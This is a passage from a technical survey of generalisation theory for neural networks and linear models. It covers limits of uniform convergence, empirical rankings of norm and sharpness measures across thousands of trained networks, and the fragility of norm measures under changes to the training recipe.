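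As the number of junk coordinates goes to infinity, the junk parts of the n training inputs become perpendicular to each other, each with squared length λ. The smallest-norm predictor can then fit the noise e_i in label i by putting weight along the junk part of input i, which adds about e_i²/λ to its squared norm. Fitting the noise in all n labels adds about σ²n/λ in total. The junk part of a new input is perpendicular to those of the training inputs, so this added weight does not affect the prediction, and the true error approaches σ², the best possible value.

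The training error is zero, so the gap also approaches σ². A bound on the gap must approach σ² to show that the predictor is as good as possible, and a bound that approaches 2σ² is too loose. The table gives the largest gap within different classes of predictors as n grows.

| Predictors in the class | Largest gap between true and training error |
|---|---|
| All those with norm up to that of the smallest-norm predictor | grows without limit |
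| Only those that the algorithm learns from typical training sets | at least 3σ² |
| Those with zero training error and norm up to the smallest norm | σ² |
| Those with zero training error and norm up to 1.1 times the smallest | 1.21σ² |

The first row fails because the squared norm grows like n/λ, while the difference between the sample and population variances shrinks only like √(λ/n), so their product grows like √(n/λ). The second row comes from flipping the signs of the junk coordinates. If there is no signal, a predictor that fits the labels of the flipped set predicts the negatives of the original labels on the original set. Its average squared error there is 4σ², while its true error is σ².

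The last two rows restrict the class to predictors that fit the training data exactly. This excludes the flipped set, on which the predictor's error is far from zero. The classical theory of learning without label noise uses the same restriction. An earlier general theorem by Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari implied a bound of this form, but with a constant of 200,000 multiplied by (ln n)³. Zhou and colleagues proved it with a constant of 1, but only for their junk-feature model. In that model, a low norm and an exact fit together guarantee good predictions, though neither is enough alone. The predictor does not need to have the smallest possible norm, which matters because training rarely finds the predictor that does.

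Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, extended the result to linear regression with Gaussian inputs in general. With high probability, every weight vector that fits all the training labels and has length at most M satisfies

true squared error ≤ (1 + a small correction) · M² · T/n

where T is the average squared length of an input. Apart from the correction, this is the square of the linear bound's ‖w‖B/√n, with the average input length in place of the largest. A refined version leaves a few directions in which the inputs vary most out of T, as long as there are far fewer of them than examples.

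They also bounded the smallest norm that can fit the labels. If w* is the true weight vector, this norm is at most about ‖w*‖ + σ√(n/T), provided that the remaining variance is spread over many more than n directions. Combining the two results gives

true squared error ≤ about (σ + ‖w*‖√(T/n))²

Suppose σ and ‖w*‖ are both 1 and T is 400. With 10,000 examples, the limit on the norm is 6 and the bound on the error is 1.44. With a million examples, the limit on the norm is 51 and the bound is 1.04, close to the unavoidable error of 1. So a norm bound can still be useful when the norm grows as fast as √n. Here the norm grows because the model fits the noise, and the bound approaches the noise level. In the one-step classification example the labels contain no noise, so a bound that approaches a constant is not useful.

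The proof by Koehler and colleagues also covers other norms, and they believe it gives the first results of this kind for predictors that minimise the sum of the absolute weights. The proof relies heavily on Gaussian inputs, although the label noise may have other distributions. They see no reason why the bound should hold only for Gaussian inputs, but leave the extension open. ReLU networks would require a larger extension, since both the model and the squared error would have to change.

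### What the trained predictor does not reveal

Bartlett and Long found a limit that also applies to one-sided bounds, and to bounds proved by any method. They too studied the smallest-norm predictor in linear regression, and considered bounds on its excess error, the amount by which its true error exceeds that of the best possible predictor. These bounds may depend only on the learned predictor, the number of examples n and the confidence level. They must hold for every distribution of a certain scale, and must not get much worse when n grows by up to a factor of two.

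"Failures of Model-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Least-Norm Interpolation" (Bartlett and Long) studies linear regression with the smallest-norm predictor that fits the training data exactly. It proves that any valid bound that depends only on the learned predictor, the sample size n and the confidence level, and that meets a mild condition on how it changes with n, is very loose on some well-behaved problems with Gaussian inputs. On these problems the predictor's excess error is, with high probability, at most a constant divided by √n, but for most values of n the bound stays above a fixed constant with probability at least 1/2.

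The proof compares two populations. In one, inputs come from a Gaussian distribution with about n² coordinates and never repeat, so the label noise that the predictor memorises never matters. The other is a fixed list of inputs drawn from the same Gaussian, only a constant factor longer than the training set, so many test inputs have already appeared in training. On those inputs the predictor returns the noisy label it memorised. For an input that appeared once, this raises the expected squared error from σ² to 2σ², so the excess error does not go away.

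Repeated inputs do not make the finite list identifiable from the learned predictor. The predictor fits only the average label of each repeated input, and Bartlett and Long gave the Gaussian population labels that are averages of a matching random number of draws. The learned predictors then have the same distribution under both populations. A bound that depends only on the predictor therefore also has the same distribution under both, so it has to be large in the harmless case as well as the harmful one.

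Koehler and colleagues explain why Bartlett and Long's result does not contradict their own theorem. Bartlett and Long rule out only bounds that cannot use the training error, whereas the theorem applies only when the training error is zero. The theorem also bounds the error itself, not the excess over σ², which cannot be computed without knowing the noise level. The assumption of Gaussian inputs matters too, because on the finite list of inputs their refined formula would give roughly σ² or less, although the true error is above σ².

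### Estimates that must work for every algorithm

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) took the question beyond linear models. They asked whether any formula based on the training set and the trained function can accurately estimate the true error for all learning algorithms and data distributions.

Let d be the VC dimension of the class. Suppose that new data are drawn evenly from d inputs that the class can label in every possible way, and that the correct labelling is chosen at random. The training set contains n examples, with n at most d/2. Now compare two kinds of algorithm, both of which fit the training set exactly:

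- A lucky algorithm has a favourite function, which it returns whenever it fits the training examples. The favourite happens to be the correct labelling, so its true error is 0.
- A guessing algorithm returns a random function among those that fit. It gets about half of the unseen inputs wrong, so its true error is at least about (d − n)/(2d), which is 1/4 or more.

Averaged over the choice of the correct labelling, the pair of training set and trained function has the same distribution in both cases. Any estimate computed from that pair therefore also has the same distribution in both cases, and in one of them it must be wrong by at least half the difference, (d − n)/(4d). This is 1/8 at n = d/2 and approaches 1/4 when n is much smaller than d. The failure affects about half of the combinations of algorithm and distribution that Gastpar and colleagues considered. Standard image classifiers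 easily meet the condition on n because their VC dimension is large.

Testing on held-out data avoids the problem. Knowing the algorithm can also help. For example, if it always returns the same function whatever the data, the training error is a good estimate of the true error. But Gastpar and colleagues proved that if an algorithm learns well on part of a rich enough class of distributions, no estimate from the training data can be accurate for it on all of them, even with a full description of the algorithm.

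They made this concrete with functions that add up multiples of the inputs and keep the remainder after division by a prime q. Any two different functions of this kind agree on only a 1/q share of all inputs, so a learned function is either perfect or almost always wrong. The algorithm prefers a certain subset of these functions and learns perfectly when the true function is in that subset. But if the subset has as many free coefficients as there are training examples, the algorithm will usually find a function in it that fits the data, even when the true function is elsewhere. With q = 11 this happens about 90% of the time, so a perfect fit is little evidence of success. Any estimate of the learned function's error is then off by at least 0.45 with a probability of more than 0.4, while choosing between the two possible errors by coin toss would be wrong half the time.

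With q = 2 these functions are parities, which indicate whether the number of 1s among certain input bits is odd. The result for parities is weaker, with an error of at least 0.25 and a probability of at least 0.14. Neural networks can represent parities, and some special architectures can learn them by gradient descent, but it is unclear how much this matters for images or text.

### Which norm bounds the theorem covers

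Gastpar and colleagues say their theorem on unknown algorithms covers bounds with spectral, Frobenius and path norms, margin bounds, PAC-Bayes bounds with a fixed prior, and some compression bounds. All of these are computed from the trained network and the training data, and most place no restrictions on the algorithm or the data distribution. Their example is a linear predictor whose inputs are spread evenly over a sphere. If the algorithm is biased towards the correct answer and finds it, its generalisation gap is zero. Yet some training points will lie very close to the decision boundary, so the margin is tiny and a margin bound is large.

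They acknowledge that others may reasonably disagree, and there are at least three reasons to. One is that the theorem is about classes too rich to learn from n examples, while a norm bound is meant for the smaller class of networks with small norms and large margins, which may not be too rich.

A bound can be useful without being accurate for every network. A norm bound guarantees that a network will do well if its norm is small compared with the margin. This guarantee can hold even when the bound is far too large for other networks, including the one in the sphere example. One can also calculate the bound for a given network to check whether it is small. The theorem does not imply that any particular bound is loose for gradient descent on CIFAR-10, and the evidence that norm bounds are loose there comes from calculating them.

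The remaining objection is that the theorem's estimate uses only the trained function, whereas a norm depends on the weights, and many settings of the weights give the same function. The distance from initialisation also depends on the starting weights. This extra information could help in principle, but the theorem covers all algorithms, including those that always represent a given function with the same weights and start from the same point. For these algorithms, the weights provide no more information than the function does, so the extra information could help only in a theorem about a particular method such as gradient descent.

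The theorem therefore applies to norm bounds as they are usually stated, but it limits what they can achieve across all cases, not how well they work in a single case. Gastpar and colleagues conclude that a bound for networks that are large compared with their training sets should state the distributions or algorithms for which it is meant to be accurate. The PAC-Bayes bound that Dziugaite and Roy calculated for MNIST does beat guessing, but Gastpar and colleagues think it rests on an unstated assumption, such as that gradient descent finds a good solution close to its starting point and that small changes to the weights do little harm there.

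Unlabelled data can also provide information about the distribution. In the last part of the thesis, after the negative results on uniform convergence, Nagarajan developed a way to estimate performance on new data from unlabelled examples. The method does not use a measure of complexity, and Nagarajan reports that it is very precise.

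## Which norms rank trained networks correctly

The negative theorems on uniform convergence imply little about the networks that people train in practice. A norm whose bound is vacuous may still be larger for networks with a larger generalisation gap, and researchers can test this by training many networks and comparing them. In early tests on a few networks, norms mostly increased with the gap. In later studies of thousands of networks, the product of spectral norms was usually larger for networks with a smaller gap.

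### True labels against random labels

Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet with plain stochastic gradient descent, without weight decay or normalisation layers, and used the same settings for every data set. The generalisation gap on CIFAR-10 reached about 0.3 with true labels and about 0.9 with random ones. The product of spectral norms followed the gap closely during training, while the overall length of the weight vector did not. The product kept growing after the gap had levelled off, but dividing it by the margin removed this growth.

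They then compared whole distributions of margins, dividing each margin by R_W‖X‖/n, where R_W is the spectral complexity from their bound and ‖X‖ measures the size of the inputs. Larger normalised margins give a smaller bound.

- MNIST had far larger normalised margins than CIFAR-10, as expected for an easier task.
- MNIST with random labels came out slightly worse than CIFAR-10 with random labels.
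- CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, looked about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels, and its test error was also high.
- Random images with the same means and covariances as the CIFAR-10 images were harder still than random labels.

The distributions stabilised over 160 passes through the data although the weights kept growing, and weight decay had no visible effect on the distributions. However, most of these comparisons keep the architecture fixed and change the data. They show that the bound is larger for harder data, but not that it correctly ranks two networks trained on the same data.

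In *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, Neyshabur and colleagues added tests of that second kind. They compared four measures, each divided by the margin: the product of Frobenius norms, the product of spectral norms, and the L1 and L2 path norms. All four were larger for a VGG network trained on random CIFAR-10 labels than for one trained on true labels, and the difference widened as the training set grew. One would expect this, because the network has to memorise each extra random label separately.

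They next trained networks to fit the same 10,000 correctly labelled images plus a "confusion set" of randomly labelled images, whose size they varied to make some networks generalise worse. All the networks fitted the 10,000 images perfectly, but both test error and the norms rose with the size of the confusion set. The norms therefore distinguished good from bad networks that fitted the same examples, although the difference again came from random labels.

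The measures did less well when the width varied. On MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough to fit the training set, and test error kept falling as networks got wider. All four measures fell up to 128 units. Above that, the L1 path norm and the product of Frobenius norms rose, and the spectral norms rose somewhat above 512 units. The L2 path norm did better, but its bound has an extra factor that depends on the number of hidden units, which cancels the improvement.

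### Counting pairs in the right order

Plots of a few networks cannot settle which measure is best, so Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, scored more than 40 measures on a much larger collection. They used Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings of the same objects. For every pair of networks, one checks whether the network with the larger measure also has the larger generalisation gap. Without ties,

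τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / (number of pairs)

Suppose three networks have generalisation gaps of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, and a measure has the values 3, 7 and 5 for them. It orders two pairs correctly and one incorrectly, so Kendall's τ is 1/3. τ is 1 for a perfect ranking, −1 for a fully reversed one and about 0 for a measure unrelated to the gap. The share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2, which is 70% when τ is 0.4.

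Only the order matters, so replacing a measure with its logarithm leaves τ unchanged, and a path norm of 10^30 is no handicap.

A measure can also get a high τ for a trivial reason. Suppose that deeper networks generalise better, and that a measure depends on depth and nothing else. It will order most pairs of different depths correctly, although it contains no information about the trained weights. Jiang and colleagues therefore introduced a second score, Ψ, which changes one hyperparameter (a setting chosen before training) at a time:

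1. Pick a hyperparameter, such as the learning rate.
2. Collect groups of networks that differ only in that hyperparameter.
3. Calculate τ within each group and average over the groups.
4. Repeat for every hyperparameter and average the results.

Their main experiment had seven hyperparameters with three values each, or 3^7 = 2,187 networks. For each hyperparameter, there are 729 groups of three networks that differ only in that hyperparameter. A measure that depends only on depth can score up to 1 on depth and about 0 on the other six, so its Ψ, the average of the seven scores, is at most about 1/7, or 0.14.

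### The 2,187 networks

Jiang and colleagues trained convolutional image classifiers on CIFAR-10, varying batch size, learning rate, weight decay, depth, width, the optimiser (the rule for turning gradients into weight updates) and the rate of dropout, which switches off random units during training. Including repeated runs and a second data set, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), they trained more than 10,000 networks.

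They stopped training each network when its cross-entropy on the training data reached 0.01. With a fixed number of training steps, some networks would have fitted the data more closely than others, and the training loss alone could have predicted the generalisation gap. Even the small differences in cross-entropy that remained around 0.01 correlated with the gap, with a τ of 0.149. They left out data augmentation because many networks could not reach the target loss with it. All the networks used batch normalisation, and each normalisation layer was merged into the weights before it before any measure was calculated.

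The path norm in the table is the L2 version, which has no width-free theorem. The parameter norm is the length of the vector of all weights. The spectral complexity is a measure for convolutional networks, related to the covering and PAC-Bayes bounds, with the reference matrices set to zero. The last two rows, included for comparison, rank networks by depth alone and by the true gap with random noise of standard deviation 0.02 added.

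| Generalisation measure | τ, CIFAR-10 | Ψ, CIFAR-10 | τ, SVHN | Ψ, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral complexity | −0.537 | −0.434 | −0.616 | −0.329 |
| Distance from initialisation | −0.263 | −0.341 | 0.177 | −0.220 |
| Parameter norm | 0.073 | 0.052 | 0.375 | 0.123 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.563 | 0.294 |
| Best sharpness measure | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.568 | 0.517 |
| Depth alone | 0.362 | 0.11 | 0.624 | about 0.14 |
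| True gap plus noise | 0.714 | 0.487 | 0.685 | 0.343 |

On CIFAR-10, the spectral complexity ordered only about 23% of pairs correctly. Reversing its ranking would have given a τ of 0.537, better than any measure in the table except the noisy true gap. Measuring distances from the starting weights instead of from zero made the scores slightly worse (−0.576 and −0.508).

The distance from initialisation also did badly, which is a problem for theories that predict better generalisation for solutions close to the starting point. Jiang and colleagues suspected that weight decay was the cause, since it pulls weights towards zero rather than towards their initial values. But the correlation was still negative among networks trained without weight decay.

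Sharpness is how easily the training error rises when the weights change. The best sharpness measure is 1 divided by the largest change in the weights, relative to their size, that keeps the training error at or below 10% even in the worst case. Its Ψ was higher than that of the true generalisation gap with noise of two percentage points added.

### Where the path norm gets its score

The path norm's τ of 0.373 on CIFAR-10 is barely above the 0.362 from depth alone, and on SVHN its τ is below depth's. But its Ψ of 0.311 is well above 0.11, so it carries information beyond depth. The CIFAR-10 scores for single hyperparameters show how much it adds.

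| Hyperparameter changed | Spectral complexity | Distance from initialisation | Parameter norm | Path norm | Best sharpness measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | −0.262 | −0.317 | 0.236 | 0.252 | 0.570 |
| Dropout | −0.762 | −0.833 | −0.516 | 0.270 | 0.148 |
| Learning rate | −0.665 | −0.718 | 0.174 | 0.049 | 0.762 |
| Depth | −0.908 | 0.526 | 0.330 | 0.934 | 0.824 |
| Optimiser | −0.131 | −0.214 | 0.187 | 0.153 | 0.297 |
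| Weight decay | −0.073 | −0.669 | 0.124 | 0.338 | 0.741 |
| Width | −0.240 | −0.166 | −0.170 | 0.178 | 0.269 |

The path norm ranks networks almost perfectly when depth varies. On the other six hyperparameters its score averages 0.21, which means it orders about 60% of pairs correctly, only a little better than chance. On the learning rate it is close to chance. A fuller table in the same paper gives the path norm a similar τ and Ψ (0.370 and 0.280) but a dropout score of −0.190, so even the sign of that score is uncertain.

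Dropout explains part of the failure of the other norms. More dropout usually reduced the generalisation gap but also tended to increase the norms, so all three of the other norm measures ranked the networks backwards when dropout changed. Jiang and colleagues call this unexpected, because a larger norm should mean more capacity to overfit.

### A product or its root

Most bounds for deep networks multiply the layer norms. Jiang and colleagues also tested measures that replace the product of squared norms with L times its L-th root, where L is the number of layers. At a fixed depth, both versions rank networks identically, so any difference in their scores must come from comparing networks of different depths.

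| Measure | Score on depth | Average score on the other six | τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of Frobenius norms | −0.909 | 0.288 | −0.297 | 0.117 |
| L times the root of the product | 0.913 | 0.288 | 0.418 | 0.378 |
| Product of spectral norms | −0.909 | −0.411 | −0.559 | −0.482 |
| L times the root of the product | 0.909 | −0.411 | 0.102 | −0.223 |

Deeper networks had larger products of layer norms but smaller generalisation gaps. Their typical layer norm was so much smaller that L times the Lth root of the product fell with depth, as the gap did. For Frobenius norms, using this quantity instead of the product is enough to move the measure from among the poorer ones to above the path norm. None of the bounds described so far contains the root, so its success is not evidence for any of them.

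Taking the root does not fix spectral norms, which rank networks backwards on all six of the other hyperparameters, so multiplication across layers is only part of their problem. Frobenius norms did well on weight decay (0.731) and learning rate (0.538), where spectral norms scored −0.142 and −0.722. Jiang and colleagues suggest that spectral norms may not be enough to capture a network's capacity.

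### Failures that averages hide

Ψ is an average, so a measure can score well while being completely wrong in some settings. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020) argued that a theory of generalisation should be judged by its worst setting, because it should hold for all the networks it claims to cover.

They trained networks with 1,000 combinations of learning rate, depth, width, training-set size and data set (CIFAR-10 or SVHN), using ten random seeds for each. Each comparison setting consists of two combinations that differ in only one hyperparameter, such as a depth of two blocks against three. Ten runs of each combination give 100 pairs of networks. The sign-error is the share of these pairs that a measure puts in the wrong order, so 0 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 1 means every pair is wrong. The average sign-error over settings corresponds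 to (1 − Ψ)/2, so a Ψ of 0.311 gives about 0.34.

The study covered 24 measures, most of them modified versions of those in the earlier study, and more than 1.6 million comparisons. Every measure, including the sharpness measures as well as the norms, had a sign-error of 1 in at least one setting. This is a severe test because one bad setting is enough to fail it, so Dziugaite and colleagues also looked at each hyperparameter separately and at the 90th percentile of the sign-errors.

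Norm-based measures did better than the others on the learning rate. In the earlier study by Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, spectral complexity and distance from initialisation scored about −0.7 on it. The networks were different, though. Dziugaite and colleagues used a single optimiser, no dropout or weight decay, and learning rates between 0.001 and 0.01, while Jiang and colleagues used the same type of optimiser with learning rates up to 0.1.

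Most measures correctly fell as the training-set size n grew, partly because Dziugaite and colleagues had divided every measure by √n. Some measures with a product of Frobenius norms still rose with n, mostly in shallow, narrow networks. Nagarajan and Kolter had found the same kind of growth on MNIST.

When depth changed, every measure had some setting in which it was wrong every time, and many were wrong in most settings. On CIFAR-10, no measure did much better than chance on average, although the path norm had scored 0.934 on depth in the earlier study. On SVHN alone, the path norm ordered the depth comparisons perfectly. How well it ranks networks of different depths therefore depends on the data and the other training settings.

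**Width.** All the measures had a worst sign-error close to 1, but there was little to predict. The generalisation gap hardly changed with width because the widest networks had only twice as many filters per layer as the narrowest, and all the networks had far more weights than they needed.

The measured gap is uncertain because it comes from a test set of 10,000 images. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore dropped pairs of networks whose gaps differed by less than about two percentage points, a threshold based on a standard bound on sampling error for a test set of that size. They also dropped any setting with too few pairs left, and only 328 of the 4,000 width settings (8.2%) remained. This filtering generally lowered the average sign-errors but barely changed the worst ones. Jiang and colleagues did not filter out pairs with similar gaps, so some of their low scores for width may reflect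 noise in the gaps.

The measures looked better when averaged over more settings. When Dziugaite and colleagues pooled all comparisons between the same two values of a hyperparameter, the worst sign-error for the path norm divided by the margin fell well below 1. Both studies also found that, on average, path norms and some PAC-Bayes measures of flatness did well and spectral measures did badly.

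They also tested whether a measure can predict the size of the generalisation gap, which is harder than predicting the order. For each measure, they fitted one straight line to all 1,000 combinations, minimising the worst-case error. Many measures beat a constant prediction, and path norms were among the best. So the path norm contains some information about generalisation, but not enough to rely on in every setting.

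### Corrupted images

The comparisons so far use test images from the same source as the training images. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, repeated the ranking test on images altered after training, with the labels and task unchanged. They used CIFAR-10-C, which contains corrupted versions of the CIFAR-10 test images, and CIFAR-10-P, which contains sequences of gradually perturbed ones. The quantity to predict was training accuracy minus accuracy on the altered images.

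The experiments used three kinds of convolutional network: a small one with three layers, a 32-layer residual network, and the type used in the two earlier studies. The average Ψ of the ten norm and margin measures was between −0.055 and 0.070 for every architecture, on both clean and altered images, which is close to no ranking ability. The table gives Ψ for single measures, averaged over the three architectures.

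| Measure | Clean test images | Corrupted images | Perturbed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | −0.060 | −0.077 | −0.116 |
| Distance from initialisation | −0.130 | 0.001 | −0.056 |
| Parameter norm | 0.030 | −0.041 | −0.072 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | 0.138 | −0.017 | −0.058 |
| Parameter norm divided by margin | 0.001 | −0.027 | −0.024 |
| 1 divided by margin | 0.051 | 0.190 | 0.233 |
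| Sharpness | 0.125 | 0.190 | 0.292 |

Nakai and colleagues calculated what they call the "path norm" as the sum of the logarithms of the layers' Frobenius norms, because they considered exact path norms intractable at scale. That sum is the logarithm of the product of Frobenius norms, so it ranks networks exactly as the product does. Its Ψ of 0.138 on clean images is close to the 0.117 that Jiang and colleagues reported for the product. The benchmark is therefore no evidence for or against the actual path norm.

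Dividing the parameter norm by the margin did worse than the margin alone. One likely reason is that dividing by the margin cancels the scale of the weights in a product of layer norms but not in the parameter norm.

There are reasons for some caution about the weak scores on clean images. Nakai and colleagues trained every network for 100 passes through the data instead of to a fixed loss, so the networks can differ in how closely they fit their training examples. They measured the spectral norms of the flattened filters, which can differ from the norms of the full convolutional layers that the theorems use. Two of the three architectures also had a fixed depth and width.

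Nakai and colleagues then used each measure to choose one network from each of 26 sets of candidates, without looking at the altered images. A choice scored 0 if it had the smallest drop in accuracy in its set and 1 if it had the largest. The best measure, a form of sharpness multiplied by the distance from initialisation, scored 0.132 on average. A simpler sharpness measure scored 0.144, accuracy on held-out clean images 0.178 and random choice 0.394. The uncertainty ranges of the first three overlap heavily, so adding a norm to sharpness brought no clear benefit. The sets included only networks with a training loss of at most 0.01, a limit that Nakai and colleagues had not fixed in advance.

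### What a ranking shows about cause

If raising the learning rate lowers both a measure and the generalisation gap, the lower measure may have shrunk the gap, or the learning rate may have affected each separately. τ and Ψ are the same in both cases. Changing one hyperparameter at a time keeps the effect of one, such as depth, from being mistaken for the effects of others, but it does not separate these two explanations.

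Jiang and colleagues tried to go further with a test based on mutual information. For each pair of networks, they recorded which had the larger measure and which had the larger gap. They then calculated how much knowing the first reduces uncertainty about the second, on a scale from 0 to 1, when up to two hyperparameters are known for both networks. They scored each measure by its lowest value over all choices of known hyperparameters, reasoning that a true cause should stay informative whichever settings are known.

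The spectral complexity scored 0.036 on this test, the path norm 0.024, the parameter norm 0.004 and the best sharpness measure 0.054. The spectral complexity beats the path norm because the test ignores direction, so a measure that consistently ranks networks in the wrong order can score as well as one that ranks them correctly. Most of the spectral complexity's information came from depth, as it fell from 0.22 with no hyperparameters known to 0.08 once depth was known.

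Dziugaite and colleagues criticise the test because, with two hyperparameters known, the other five can still affect both the measure and the generalisation gap. Fixing all seven would not help, because no variation would remain and every measure would score zero.

Dziugaite and colleagues use a support vector machine to show why a norm can be useful without being a cause of good generalisation. A support vector machine is the linear classifier with the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. A bound that depends on the length of this vector can be accurate for classifiers trained this way, but scaling the vector up after training changes the bound without changing the error. The norm results from how the training rule and the data interact, so it can indicate how hard the data were to separate, but only until someone changes it by other means. They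 conclude that insisting on causal measures could rule out some that work well over a wide range of settings.

A wrong ranking is stronger evidence against a norm than a correct ranking is for it. If increasing dropout raises the spectral complexity and shrinks the generalisation gap, the change in spectral complexity cannot explain the smaller gap in those networks. The theorem still holds, because the gap remains below the bound, but a vacuous bound lets the gap fall while the bound rises.

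A more direct test of cause would be to add the measure to the training objective and see whether lowering it improves the test error. Jiang and colleagues decided against this for two reasons. The extra term can make training harder, so a failure might be due more to the optimiser than to the measure. Ordinary training may also already tend to produce networks with a low value of the measure, and nobody can turn off that tendency to make a clean comparison.

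## How norm measures respond to changes in the training recipe

Ranking tests check whether a measure changes with the generalisation gap, but one can also check whether it stays stable when the gap does. Small changes to the training recipe, such as a different optimiser or learning rate, often leave a network's test error almost unchanged, so a measure that reflects generalisation should barely change either. In their position paper, Zhang and Louis call a measure fragile if it fails this test, and most of the norms they tried failed it.

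### One network, three recipes

The experiments trained ResNet-50 on between 100 and 50,000 images from FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, and changed one setting at a time. The two optimisers were stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, which carries part of each weight update over into the next, and Adam, which also adjusts the step size separately for each weight. The path norm is the L2 version, divided by √n as in a bound, where n is the number of training images.

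| Optimiser | Learning rate | Path norm on the smallest training sets | As n grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 0.01 | about 10^5 | falls steadily |
| Adam | 0.01 | about 0.1 | changes direction |
| Adam | 0.001 | 10^5 to 10^6 | falls by four orders of magnitude |

The test error was nearly the same in all three cases. Dividing by √n explains little of the decreases, because √n grows only 22-fold between 100 and 50,000 images. Under SGD the path norm fell faster than the test error, so it exaggerated the benefit of more data. Dividing it by the margin as well lowered the SGD curve about tenfold but did not change its shape. Zhang and Louis suspect that each recipe selects a different kind of solution, as in their linear-regression results.

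Other norms behaved similarly. For DenseNet-121, another image classifier, the Frobenius distance from initialisation fell and then rose as n increased under Adam, but fell steadily under SGD at the same learning rate of 0.01.

The measures also kept changing after the networks had fitted every training image. With SGD, ResNet-50 reached that point after about 27 passes through the data, when its path norm was around 500, and the norm then slowly declined. With Adam at the same learning rate, it took about 114 passes, and the path norm climbed from 0.01 to 1 and was still rising after the network had fitted the data. Cross-entropy has no finite minimum, which could explain the rise under Adam but not the decline under SGD. Zhang and Louis suggest that Adam amplifies the growth of the weights while SGD with momentum restrains it, but they did not test this explanation separately.

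Label noise gave the most awkward result. The experiment used 10,000 images sorted into two classes, and a growing share of the labels was corrupted. With SGD at a learning rate of 0.001, the path norm lay between 10^4 and 10^5 and fell as more labels were corrupted. At a learning rate of 0.1, it was close to zero and rose. Adam showed a similar reversal between learning rates of 0.001 and 0.01. Neyshabur and colleagues had found that path norms were larger for random labels than for true ones and counted this in their favour, but that finding may depend on the learning rate.

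### How large the typical swing is

Curves like these could be extreme cases, so Zhang and Louis also scored each measure across many networks. They trained three architectures on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 with seven learning rates, two optimisers, two stopping rules and eight random seeds. Within each combination of architecture and data set, they took every pair of networks whose test errors differed by at most one percentage point and compared the two values of each measure. The table shows their scores converted into the typical ratio between the larger and the smaller value.

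| Measure | Typical ratio |
|---|---|
| Number of weights | 1 |
| PAC-Bayes measure, noise in proportion to each weight | 1.09 |
| Frobenius norms relative to spectral norms | 1.14 |
| 1 divided by margin | 1.23 |
| PAC-Bayes measure, same noise for every weight | 1.7 |
| Parameter norm | 2.4 |
| Path norm divided by margin | 2.6 |
| Path norm | 2.9 |
| Distance from initialisation | 4.1 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | 10^20 |
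| Product of spectral norms | 10^28 |

The path norm typically varies by a factor of about 3, far less than the learning curves suggest. For ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST, the factor is 4.8. Products of layer norms vary much more because small changes multiply across layers. A twofold change in each of 50 layers changes the product by a factor of about 10^15. Replacing the product of spectral norms with L times its L-th root reduces the variation to a factor of 2.4.

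Dividing by the margin barely reduces the variation, whereas comparing one norm with another, or scaling the noise to each weight, removes most of it. But stability alone is not enough, since the number of weights is perfectly stable and Zhang and Louis acknowledge that it is a poor measure of complexity for modern networks.

### Weights that can grow without changing the function

In a plain ReLU network, dividing a norm measure by the margin cancels the scale of the weights. If a normalisation layer follows every weight matrix, this no longer works, because larger weights leave the margins unchanged. A network is called scale-invariant if multiplying all its trainable weights by the same positive number does not change its output.

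In such a network, multiplying the weights by c divides the gradient by c. Gradient descent with learning rate η and weight decay λ, without momentum, updates the weights θ by

θ_t = (1 − ηλ) · θ_(t−1) − η · ∇L(θ_(t−1))

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss. Let α = 1 − ηλ, and define a second run whose weights are v_t = θ_t/α^t. Dividing the update by α^t and using the rule for the gradient gives

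v_t = v_(t−1) − (η/α^(2t−1)) · ∇L(v_(t−1))

The second run has no weight decay, and its learning rate grows exponentially. Its weights are always a positive multiple of those in the first run, so the two networks make identical predictions at every step. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, its weights are 148 times as large as the first run's after 100,000 steps. With five normalised layers, its path norm and product of norms are larger by a factor of 148^5, or about 7 × 10^10.

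Li and Arora proposed the exponential schedule in 2019. Zhang and Louis proved an exact version for SGD with momentum. Their version allows a range of growth rates if the weight decay also changes over time. They trained a fully connected network on MNIST, with normalisation after every hidden layer and a fixed output layer. As they raised the growth rate, the path norm and several PAC-Bayes measures increased by many orders of magnitude, while the test error hardly changed.

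The theorem shows that a norm can grow freely, but not that this growth caused the ResNet-50 curves. It also applies to measures that use the raw weights, which a bound derived for a normalised network need not use. Than's bound, for example, cancels the scale through the Lipschitz constants of the normalisation layers. Jiang and colleagues also removed the free scale, but their spectral measures still ranked networks backwards, so removing it does not fix those measures.

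Single ReLU units can also be rescaled without changing the network's function, and this rescaling affects PAC-Bayes bounds but not path norms. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025) show in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* that even with a single hidden unit, the bound's distance term, K, grows with the square of the rescaling factor when that factor is large.

They therefore search for the rescaling that makes K smallest, using an algorithm that provably converges to the minimum. On fully connected networks for MNIST and a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, this typically reduced K by a factor of about 4 and the bound by a factor of about 2, which made some vacuous bounds non-vacuous. A distribution over path weights and their signs would give a K at least as small, but there is no general way to calculate that K, even for Gaussian weights.

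*Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) gives a bound that stays the same under any smooth reparameterisation. However, the bound covers only networks close to a given one, so it is not directly comparable with norm-based bounds.

### A stable measure that misses the data

A PAC-Bayes measure that did well in earlier rankings has the opposite problem. It is

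√( (‖w‖²/(4σ²) + ln(n/δ) + 10)/n )

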